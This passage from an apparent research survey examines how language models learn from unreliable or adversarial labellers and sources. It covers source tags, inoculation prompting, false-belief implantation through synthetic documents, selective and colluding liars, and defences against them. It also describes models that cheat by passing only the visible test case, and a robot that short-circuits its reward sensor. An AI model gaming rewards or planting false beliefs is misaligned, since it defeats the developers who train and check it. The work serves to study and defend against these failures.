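The same study also shows that marking a source does little on its own to make a model distrust it. To stop the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations, Slocum and colleagues began every false document with the same marker and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages without it. The marker perfectly separated false documents from ordinary ones, yet the model still accepted most of the plausible falsehoods when questioned without the marker. The web pages weren't chosen to contradict the claims, so little in the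 training data connected the marker with falsehood.

Sources have more influence when a model reads conflicting claims in its prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models consistently preferred the more credible source in this setting. Repeating the other source's claim could reverse this preference, and instructions in the prompt didn't prevent the reversal well enough. The paper also describes a fine-tuning method that makes models less sensitive to repetition while keeping their original preferences between sources. Repetition would favour a labeller like C, who supplies half of the pool.

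### Truthful personas

Most training text has no tag that shows how reliable it is. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that a model can infer reliability from the text itself. In their account, truthful writers resemble each other in style and in the facts they accept, and so do untruthful ones. A model that learns to recognise these groups, or personas, can better predict what else a writer in each group would say. This idea is a forerunner of the persona account of emergent misalignment.

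Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, then tested it on 164 questions about unrelated facts. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, including on a second set of misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, AI judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Second set, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
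| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |

Since no training question revealed the answer to a test question, the model must have learned something more general. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't make it more truthful, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement. Part of the improvement may come from a pattern in the benchmark, where many questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often right. On the second set, untruthful training clearly harmed performance, but the gain from truthful training was within the margin of error.

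Joshi and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment using arithmetic with four invented operators. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Every equation began with a letter identifying the agent that had supposedly written it. In the training data, three agents used all four operators. Four others, ranging from mostly untruthful to mostly truthful, used only three, and the researchers tested what a small model would predict for these agents on the fourth.

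In one version, two of the first three agents were truthful on every operator and the third was untruthful on all of them. The model then extended each new agent's reputation to the fourth operator, giving true answers for the most truthful agent and false ones for the least truthful. In the other version, the first three agents were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The model gave false answers even for the most truthful new agent, apparently because the agent it most resembled was wrong on the fourth operator. A model can therefore extend a source's reputation to a new subject, but this depends on other sources having been consistently honest or dishonest across subjects.

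Joshi and colleagues also used probes to see how the model chose between answers. Whichever agent's letter came first, the probes could recover the true answer from the model's last layer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time. The model had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent.

This makes inversion conceivable for yes/no labels with source marks. A model could work out the right answer internally and reverse it whenever C's name appears. Training on C's labels would then push the internal answer in the right direction, even though the labels were wrong. But the ordinary loss would be just as low if the model learned C's answers as a separate task, unrelated to A's. None of these experiments tests which of the two a language model would learn.

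### Falsehoods that come together

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned the persona idea into a simple calculation. Suppose a text makes two claims about different subjects. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both are random. A model that recognises from the first claim which kind of text it is reading can be certain of the second claim when the text is true, and knows to guess when it isn't. A model that can't tell has to spread its bets. Its additional loss is −log ρ on true texts and −log(1 − ρ) on false ones, if there are very many possible wrong answers. On average, this comes to

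additional loss = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

which is 1 bit when half of the texts are true, 0.47 bits when 90% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The ordinary loss therefore rewards a model for tracking truthfulness, although nobody has labelled anything as true or false. The reward is largest when honest and false texts are equally common.

Small models trained on such data first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true texts from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues traced how the simplest model does this. It compares the answer it has memorised with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out, and a later step that rescales the model's internal activity makes it more confident about the next claim. If they differ, it becomes less confident.

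To check whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as having certainly happened or certainly not. Two events from the same article were both labelled as not having happened about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. However, an event that didn't happen isn't the same as a false claim, since an accurate article can mention a summit that was cancelled.

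This can help against a bad labeller if a training document contains many of C's claims, because the model can use the early ones to judge how reliable the later ones are. If each example is one question with one unmarked label, the model has nothing earlier in the text by which to recognise C.

### Source marks in pretraining

Developers can also add source marks during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the text was useful, meaning that each person's details came up 100 times. The rest was junk, which described so many people that the model saw each of them too rarely to learn anything. Adding the junk cut the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful part alone.

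Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss of stored knowledge to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 repetitions instead of 100, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it had from 100 repetitions without any junk. Nobody told the model what the token meant, so it must have learned that marked text was worth memorising. The experiment shows that a mark can direct what a model memorises, but the junk was random rather than false and never contradicted the useful biographies, so it does not show that a mark helps a model choose between true and false claims.

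In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its website's address. The last 10% used documents without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 50% more text to reach the same score.

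After training, the model also answered differently depending on which address began the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues found that the method also worked when they replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that the addresses or codes mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. This is encouraging because it suggests the method could work with labellers' names, which usually mean nothing to a model.

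Later studies found limits. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only fine-grained marks noticeably speed up pretraining, and that combining website addresses with quality scores brings no additional benefit. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that marks make a model worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage. A model trained with the source always marked has less need to infer it from the text.

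Models that train only on marked text also do worse without marks. When Gao and colleagues left out the final phase, their model scored 28.8% on a difficult science test without addresses, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training. A developer who marks the labels of A, B and C might therefore also finish training with unmarked examples, so that the model can answer unmarked questions. If those examples came from the whole pool, the final phase would be source-blind training again, and because C supplies half of the labels, it would push the model toward the reversed answers. Using only trusted labels, or only A's and B's, would avoid this.

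## When telling the model that a source is false does not work

A developer who already distrusts a source could put a plain warning that its claims are false on every training document from that source, instead of leaving the model to work out the source's reputation. Language models fine-tuned on such documents mostly end up believing the claims anyway, whereas a person who read the warning would learn what the source claims without believing it.

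### Warnings that barely lower belief

Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that paired invented claims with warnings that they were false. Qwen3.5-397B treated the claims as true 2.5% of the time before training and 88.6% of the time afterwards. Training on documents without warnings raised the rate to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

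Putting warnings around every sentence or labelling the claims as fiction didn't stop models from learning the claims as true. Models mostly learned a negation correctly only when the sentence itself denied the event. Yet when the same documents were in the prompt rather than the training data, the model treated the claims as false. Models can also pick up bad behaviour from chat transcripts marked as malicious.

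Slocum and colleagues had found much the same in 2025 with their generated documents about false claims. In one version, each opened with a sentence explaining that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. Another version added a summary of the claim and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both warnings lowered belief in egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more conspicuous heading, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

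Knowing about the technique didn't protect the model either. Slocum and colleagues first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining how researchers implant false beliefs with generated documents. When they then used the technique on that model, it worked as well as before.

### Reading a warning and learning from it

When Slocum and colleagues asked these models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. But the warnings fail when the models are trained on the documents.

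Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for this difference inside Qwen3-8B. They put a false fact in a tagged part of the prompt, translated the model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The count was much higher than when the prompt contained no fact. After the model had trained on documents asserting a particular falsehood, that falsehood no longer raised the count, but other falsehoods still did. The training therefore seems to stop the model from internally representing the claim as false, at least as far as this method can detect.

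Models can also misinterpret prompts. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions, along with a prediction from a source that the prompt described as right 0% of the time. Such a prediction rules out the option it names, but both models moved towards that option.

The training loss may explain why a warning that works in the prompt fails in training. Each training step makes the words of a document more probable, including those of a false claim, even if a neighbouring sentence warns that the claim is false. The model could lower the loss equally well by learning that the claim appears only after such warnings or by learning the claim as a fact, because no training example penalises the latter. If the claim itself is negated, a model that has learned it without the negation predicts the wrong words, so the loss favours the correct version.

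In an experiment on real misinformation, models closely followed the wording of the claims they were trained on. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. Facebook posts reported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) varied the number and the wording separately in the training passages. When the passages described arrests for arson, the models asserted such arrests in 58.3% of answers if the number was 24 and 66.7% if it was 183. When the passages described charges, the models never asserted arrests for arson, with either number.

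### Prompts that ask for the bad behaviour

A related technique seems to contradict these results. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, begin each training example with an instruction asking for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn. They remove the instruction after training, and the model then shows much less of that behaviour.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

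Tan and colleagues also tried this on the broad misalignment that can follow from training on insecure code. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented almost all of it. A prompt about writing code, with no mention of any fault in the code, did not help, so the instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that cheated by passing only the test case in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model later cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, even though all the training solutions cheated. Instructions that made the untrained model behave badly more often usually worked better in training, with correlations between 0.57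 and 0.90. Small changes in wording also mattered. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Tan and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising. Suppose a model would normally reply in Spanish 1% of the time, and the instruction raises this to 90%. The size of the training update from a Spanish example is proportional to one minus that probability, a factor that falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Training then puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

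### Content and spread

The findings on negation neglect and inoculation can both be true if models learn the content of bad training examples in either case, and an inoculation prompt only limits how far the effects spread to other behaviour. The experiment with insecure code fits this explanation, because the inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent but rarely gave malicious answers to other questions.

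But inoculation can also keep a model from learning the content. The models that Wichers and colleagues trained cheated less on programming tasks, and Tan and colleagues' model stopped speaking Spanish altogether. An inoculation prompt seems to limit whatever behaviour it instructs the model to show. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" tells the model to be malicious but doesn't mention insecure code, which Tan and colleagues suggest may be why the insecure code remained.

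Slocum and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison. They trained a model on chats that repeated a false claim, after a system prompt saying that the claim was false and telling the model to pretend it was true. When the trained model was tested without that prompt, it no longer believed the claim. Warnings in the same chat format lowered belief only in egregious claims. The request to pretend therefore mattered more than the information that the claim was false.

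They suggest that training then changes a role-playing part of the model without changing its ordinary truthful character. Surprise alone can't explain the difference, because the longer warning also summarised the claim in advance. The format also matters, since with documents instead of chats, the instruction to pretend reduced belief in the claim but didn't prevent it entirely.

Inoculation confines a behaviour without removing it. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a dataset that implants a Hitler persona gave misaligned answers 11% of the time, and inoculated ones 6%. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the inoculated models' rate to 13%. Other prompts can also bring the behaviour back, including harmless ones and ones that ask for the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that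 the prompts that do this most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produces.

### Why a tag can work where a warning fails

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that meaningless tags led models to discount a bad source, which seems odd given that a warning in plain English doesn't. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because their models still absorbed some of that source's statements. The experiments also differ in several ways that could matter.

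The most important difference may be whether anything in the training data contradicts the source. In the experiment with tags, the training questions contradicted it, and tags unrelated to the truth had no effect. The documents with warnings came with no such questions. Warnings did lower belief in egregious falsehoods, which the model's existing knowledge contradicts. This is indirect evidence that contradiction matters for warnings too, but it isn't a clean test, because egregious claims are also harder to implant without any warning.

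Sutradhar and Roger show that a model can learn what a mark means from the text that follows it. They placed thousands of false facts in a tag, each followed by a document that treated the fact as true. They also added some true facts to the training data so that the tag itself wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. The model learned to believe facts in the tag that it had never seen in training. On simple questions, it acted on them without mentioning the prompt 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. A warning followed by thousands of documents that treat the claim as true might likewise teach a model to ignore warnings, though neither Sutradhar and Roger nor Slocum and colleagues tested this.

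A model can also learn what a mark means before it sees the bad data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when the token is present but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the token in the prompt. When the token was later left out, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that was fine-tuned with the same prompts but hadn't been trained on the documents. The result didn't hold reliably for models with 30 and 550 billion weights, and an ordinary inoculation prompt suppressed the dangerous advice better.

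Another possible difference is whether the training data offers a competing answer, though a competing answer alone doesn't make a model favour the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million weights, gave the right solution 59.0% of the probability. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, as those of a flipper like C do, it gave 48.8%, close to the 50% it would give by copying the proportions in the data.

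Marking one source works much better when the training data also includes competing answers from another, at least for behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, and it replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish half only, the model reliably replied in French.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) built a similar contrast for hazardous biology. Their model learned to give the hazardous answer after a special token and to refuse the same question without it. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on general tests fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training alone cut hazardous accuracy further, to 1.9%, but also cut the general average to 47.9%.

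For false claims, a competing answer can't be necessary, because the tags made a difference even for new aliases with only one statement each. None of these studies combined a verbal warning on a false claim with an unmarked statement of the right answer.

Repetition could also matter. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents and found that belief usually appears between 2,000 and 10,000. They didn't combine this with warnings, so a warning might still work for a claim that appears only a few times. The tag experiment used short statements about many different people, whereas the warnings failed with thousands of documents about one claim.

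The position of the mark matters too. In the word-order tests with tags, the model showed no preference for the reliable source's names when the tag came last. A language model predicts text from left to right, so a tag after the name can't affect its prediction of that name. But putting the mark first isn't enough by itself, because the warnings that Slocum and colleagues put at the top of each document also failed.

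### Keep, rewrite or remove

Tian and Rizoiu compared the three things a developer can do with distrusted text. They trained models on the false bushfire posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text in their place, with three runs each. They then asked the models for summaries and briefings about the fires, and separately for the number of people charged. They used a fixed rule to check whether the number a model gave exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number was 24.

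| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests (of 36) | Wrong decisions based on the number (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 | 86 |
| Corrected posts | 3 | 48 |
| Neutral text | 1 | 68 |

Removing the posts was about as effective as correcting them at preventing the false story, but correcting them led to fewer wrong decisions. Neither method fully worked, since no model gave the true number at the end of training. The comparison covers only one family of claims, but it supports correcting posts when the developer knows the truth and removing them otherwise.

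Correcting a model after it has learned false statements is less dependable. In other experiments, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals and then continued training on text that left out those countries. The number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, but in one experiment it didn't restore decisions that depended on them. When a fixed rule used the model's yes/no answers to choose among eight cities, it picked the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The drop in accuracy was much smaller when the original false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them.

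False documents may also weaken a model's general ability to tell true statements from false ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to estimate how strongly Llama-3 8B represents a statement as true. Before training, true statements scored 0.88 higher than false ones on average. Training on each of three egregious falsehoods separately reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, while training on ordinary dialogue left it unchanged. But training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliar material rather than falsehood.

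Rewriting C's yes/no labels is simple. If trusted checks have shown that C nearly always flips them, the developer can reverse the labels before training, so the model never trains on the false versions. Rewriting answers to open questions also requires knowing the right answer. If the checks leave doubt about C, removing its labels is safer.

A developer who has to keep C's answers, perhaps so the model can recognise them later, could write them as reports of what C answered and add the trusted answers to the same questions. The reports would be true as written, and the trusted answers would provide the contradiction missing from the documents with warnings. The experiments with news sources and tags make this approach plausible, but they used invented descriptions and identities, not yes/no labels.

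## Labellers who lie selectively or together

C is easy to catch because it flips nearly every answer. A labeller who lies about only a few chosen questions can be more accurate overall than A, and any method that gives each labeller a single trust value will give this one a high value.

### Right 95 times in 100

Suppose a labeller, L, knows the answers to 100 yes/no questions. It answers 95 honestly and lies about the other five. Its 95% accuracy gives it a log-odds weight of 2.94. Two labellers like B, who are each right 80% of the time, have a combined weight of 2.77 when they agree. If these three answer all 100 questions, L's answer decides the weighted vote on every question, including the five it lies about.

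The problem is hard to see in the overall score, because the weighted vote gets 95 questions right and a plain majority vote would average 94.4. The weights are the best possible for labellers whose errors fall at random, and by that standard L's weight is justified. But the weighted vote is always wrong on the five questions that L lies about, while the majority vote would be right 64% of the time. If those five questions are all about the safety of one drug, the slightly higher overall score doesn't make up for getting them all wrong.

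The other two labellers' answers can help a developer find L's lies. On average, both contradict L on 3.2 of its five lies and 3.8 of its 95 honest answers. If the developer looks up the right answer to a question where both disagree with L, the chance of finding a lie is almost half, compared with one in twenty for a question picked at random.

Trust values learned during training have the same weakness. If L supplies most of the labels on the topic it lies about, a high trust value for L pushes the model further toward the false answers.

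### Honest until a lie pays

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explained why an enemy might behave like L. In his models, one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, judging only by the other's actions. Someone who keeps providing accurate and valuable information becomes credible. An enemy can therefore build credibility by telling the truth, then exploit it when the gain from a lie is large enough.

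For example, suppose an enemy gains a question's stake by misleading the learner and loses the same amount by answering honestly, because an honest answer helps the learner. Suppose also that its first lie ends its influence. If four questions with a stake of 1 come before one with a stake of 10, lying at once gains 1, while waiting to lie on the last question loses 4 and then gains 10, for a net gain of 6. An enemy that waits gives the same first four answers as a friend, so no analysis of those answers can tell the two apart.

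One wrong answer may not end a labeller's influence, because honest labellers make mistakes too. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to sources whose information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. The public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie or an honest error, so a dishonest source can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out.

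Suppose an honest labeller errs on 5% of questions, and a liar with the same knowledge also reverses its answer on 5% of them, independently of its errors. The liar is then wrong 9.5% of the time. A developer who starts with even odds that this labeller is lying would need about 175 trusted labels to reach odds of 20 to 1. If honest labellers never erred, the first lie on a question with a trusted label would be enough to identify the liar.

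### What an adviser with a motive can convey

Sobel's enemy profits from the listener's uncertainty about its motives. When the listener knows the adviser's interests, the theory of cheap talk applies. It covers messages that the adviser loses nothing by sending and that the listener can't verify. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is one equilibrium if the two sides want the same thing. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, neither side does better in any equilibrium than it would under babbling, in which the messages have nothing to do with the truth. C's constant flipping is not an equilibrium, because once the learner inverts C's labels, C would do better to stop flipping.

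Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly align. The better-informed sender observes a value and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reveals only which range contains the true one.

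Suppose the quality of a chatbot's answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer wants the score to match the quality, the labeller wants it to be 0.1 too high, and each one's loss is proportional to the square of the score's distance from what they want. The developer can't trust a precise report, because the labeller would add 0.1 to it. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which the developer reads as scores of 0.15 and 0.65. At a quality of exactly 0.3, the labeller wants a score of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the labeller wanted scores to be 0.25 too high or more, the developer could learn nothing from its messages.

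A known slant therefore makes a labeller's reports coarser instead of reversing them. A developer may learn as much from such a labeller by asking for "good" or "bad" as by asking for a precise score.

### The most confusable wrong answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, a liar can also choose the wrong answer that is hardest to detect. In *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, Dawson and Polikar (2021) simulated adversaries who give their second-best guess. For example, an adversary who thinks an image shows a 4 that could pass for a 9 labels it 9. If the image is really a 9, the adversary has given the right answer by accident. Because the false label depends on the image, the learner can't correct it with a fixed rule.

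The labellers were neural networks, each trained on its own small set of images of handwritten digits or house numbers. Honest labellers mislabelled about 8% of the handwritten digits and 9% of the house numbers. Each training image had only one label. In one attack, nine honest labellers supplied 1,000 digit labels each, and a single adversary supplied up to 49,000, or 84% of the total. In the other, all labellers supplied the same number of labels, and up to nine out of ten were adversaries.

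Three leading methods for learning from noisy labels, which all ignored who gave each label, failed as the number of adversarial labels grew. Dawson and Polikar's own method trains a separate model to imitate each labeller and has every model label all the images. It then combines these labels and trains a final classifier on the result with one of the noise-resistant methods. An adversary that floods the dataset with labels therefore counts as only one labeller in ten, and the method stayed accurate even under the heaviest flooding. It also tolerated more adversaries than the other methods did, but failed when there were too many.

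These adversaries lied about every image. An imitation of a selective liar would be accurate on most questions and would probably receive a high weight, as L does.

### Labellers who lie together

Collusion makes the problem with L much worse, because the formula assumes independent errors and so counts a shared lie once for each labeller who tells it. Three labellers with L's record who lie about the same five questions have a combined weight of 8.83, which is enough to outvote four labellers like A who all contradict them, with a combined weight of 8.79.

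Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for colluders in the pattern of agreement between labellers. They assume that honest labellers err independently and follow the Dawid–Skene model. With K possible answers, such a labeller has a confusion matrix of K² entries. After scaling each entry by the square root of how common the right answer is, these entries form a list of numbers, v. The rate at which two honest labellers i and j agree is then

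agreement = vᵢ · vⱼ

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries. Lists of K² numbers can vary in only K² independent directions. Once there are more than K² honest labellers, the agreement rates of one can therefore be written as a weighted mix of the others'. Colluders' agreement with each other doesn't have to fit this pattern.

The method first separates this regular pattern from chance irregularities, then divides the labellers into two groups, putting together those whose agreement rates can be built from one another's. It needs more than four honest labellers for yes/no questions, more than nine for questions with three possible answers and more than 100 for questions with ten. To decide which group is honest, it also needs outside information, either that most labellers are honest or that a particular one is. If one labeller is known to be honest, the method can in principle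 cope with a large majority of adversaries. Once it has identified the honest group, it condenses the suspects' labels into a single vote and combines that vote with the honest labellers' answers.

Traganitis and Giannakis tested this on 60 simulated labellers, who each answered about a fifth of 5,000 three-choice questions. The adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on a chosen share of the questions. When they answered the rest correctly, the method detected them almost perfectly. When they imitated honest labellers' ordinary errors on the rest, it detected them reliably only if they were numerous or corrupted many questions. When 30% of the labellers were adversaries and corrupted few questions, the method put everyone in one group and found no adversaries.

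The method fails here because a rare shared lie barely changes how often two labellers agree. On yes/no questions, two labellers like B agree 68% of the time, or 69.6% if they also lie together on 5% of the questions. Two labellers in the simulation shared about 200 questions, and chance alone typically moves an agreement rate over that many questions by about 3.3 points. The method combines many pairs, but each pair adds very little evidence about a rare lie.

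### What a vote can guarantee

Detection may fail, so Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study how well a learner can do without it. They assume that up to k of n experts are adversaries who know the right answer, see the honest experts' reports and can collude. Honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way. The learner aims to minimise its regret, which is its extra error compared with an ideal learner that sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related.

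For ordinary error, the best rule is the truncated mean, familiar from sports judging. The learner drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, honest experts err at a rate e on both, and a share γ of all experts are adversaries, the worst-case regret is

regret = e (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ)

For experts as accurate as B, this is 0.20 with no adversaries, 0.225 with 10% and 0.35 with 30%. At 37.5% it reaches 0.5, the same as always answering yes. Beyond that share, no rule has a better guarantee than a constant answer, even though most of the experts are still honest.

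The number of experts doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand experts are no safer than ten with the same share of adversaries, because in the worst case the honest experts' errors coincide. The rule also requires an estimate of k, and a wrong estimate raises the regret roughly in proportion to the error.

Actual performance can be much better than these guarantees. Guo and Kong combined 100 image classifiers, each about 85% accurate, and added adversaries who always opposed the honest majority. A randomised version of the truncated mean and the ordinary majority vote were each right about 96% of the time. The truncated mean is a useful safeguard mainly when honest errors are strongly correlated, as they can be among AI labellers.

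### Corrupted rewards

The same limits appear in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

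Their first theorem shows that no agent can do well without assumptions about the corruption. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r, between 0 and 1, becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, which is another form of the sign ambiguity. It therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to one per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. This makes any agent's worst-case regret at least half the largest regret possible.

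Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds in which only a few states (situations the agent can be in) give false rewards, high rewards are common and the agent can move freely. They compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. If two or more states may be corrupt, both agents can still lose almost all of the possible reward, with losses of up to 90% per step when there are ten risky states. The second agent reasons correctly, but it sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observations that could contradict a false reward.

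The guarantee holds again if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states, for example through a human's evaluation of a situation the agent isn't in. If at most q states give corrupted information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states of any kind, most of which must be giving correct information. The agent's average regret then shrinks to zero over time.

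For labellers, the result means that three labels per question are enough to correct for one liar and five are enough for two, even if the liars coordinate and choose carefully which questions to lie about. However, the proof assumes that every uncorrupted source is always right. With two honest labellers like B, the majority is right on only 64% of the questions that the third labeller lies about. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors, but expect errors in human judgement to need a different analysis.

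### Defences and their costs

A developer can measure reliability separately for each topic. If L's five lies all concern one drug, its accuracy on that topic is zero, and three checks there would turn its weight negative. This requires more checks, since five on each of 20 topics is 100 per labeller. The developer must also guess how the liar chooses which questions to lie about, because a liar who targets one manufacturer's drugs could still look reliable on drugs in general.

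A model could learn on which items each labeller is unreliable, but Ibrahim and colleagues call it fundamentally challenging to separate reliability that varies by item from the right answers. One method they describe, COINNet, makes this possible by assuming that each labeller has a fixed confusion matrix with occasional exceptions. On three image collections with human labels, it scored 93.7%, 92.1% and 87.6%, compared with 81.1%, 90.1% and 87.2% for the best of the other methods. The labellers were ordinary people, so these results don't show how it would handle someone who deliberately chooses which items to mislabel.

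Unannounced checks prevent a liar from behaving well only when someone is looking. They are expensive when lies are rare. If L lies about one question in 20, it takes 45 random checks to have a 90% chance of including at least one lie, and if it lies about one in 1,000, it takes about 2,300. Checks can still deter a liar they would seldom catch. If an undetected lie gains g, exposure costs the labeller F, and a check always exposes a lie, then lying doesn't pay once the chance of a check exceeds

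g / (g + F)

With F = 9, a 10% chance is enough to deter a lie worth 1, but deterring a lie worth 81 requires a 90% chance. This is a reason to check high-stakes questions most often, although they may also be the hardest to check. The developer has to know what a lie is worth to the labeller, who may care about a question that looks trivial to everyone else. Deterrence also weakens near the end of a contract, when a labeller has little future income to lose.

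A developer can limit the damage from a lie without detecting it by capping each labeller's influence. If the developer caps every weight at B's 1.39, L and the two labellers like B have equal votes. The overall score falls from 95 to 94.4, but the vote gets 64% of L's five chosen questions right instead of none. In fine-tuning, a similar cap would keep each source below half of the labels on any topic. Caps discard some of what honest experts know, and they fail if one person controls several accounts. Three colluders with capped weights still outvote two honest labellers, so a cap has to apply to each group of labellers who may be working together as a whole, including near copies of the same AI model.

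Payment can make honesty more attractive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to advisers who can withhold information but can't lie. In between, where lying is possible but carries a penalty, some advisers reveal the truth while others still exaggerate. A developer without trusted labels can use peer prediction, which pays each labeller according to how their answers relate to those of others. Guo and Kong cite a scheme for mixed crowds that makes honesty close to the best strategy for labellers who care about the payment. It doesn't change the behaviour of adversaries, who may earn more from lying than any developer would pay for a label.

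Rewarding a good reputation can even make honest people lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants what the decision maker wants but could be mistaken for someone biased. If her honest advice is what a biased adviser would say, she has a reason to say the opposite. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. A developer who dismisses labellers for suspicious answers gives honest ones the same reason to avoid any answer a liar might give, even when it is right.

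## Testing whether a model has discounted a source

Whichever training method a developer uses, the model may have absorbed C's labels, discounted them or inverted them. If it absorbed them, it gives the same answers as C. If it discounted them, it answers as it would have without them. If it inverted them, it has used C's wrong labels to learn the right answers.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reliably show which of these happened, because a model that was already accurate on the subject can score well without learning anything from C. For example, REALM can't invert labels, but on one set of questions it scored within 1.3 points of a model trained on clean labels. REALM's trust values aren't enough either, because they show how much weight C's labels had at the end of training, not what the model learned from them earlier.

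### Four tests and their expected scores

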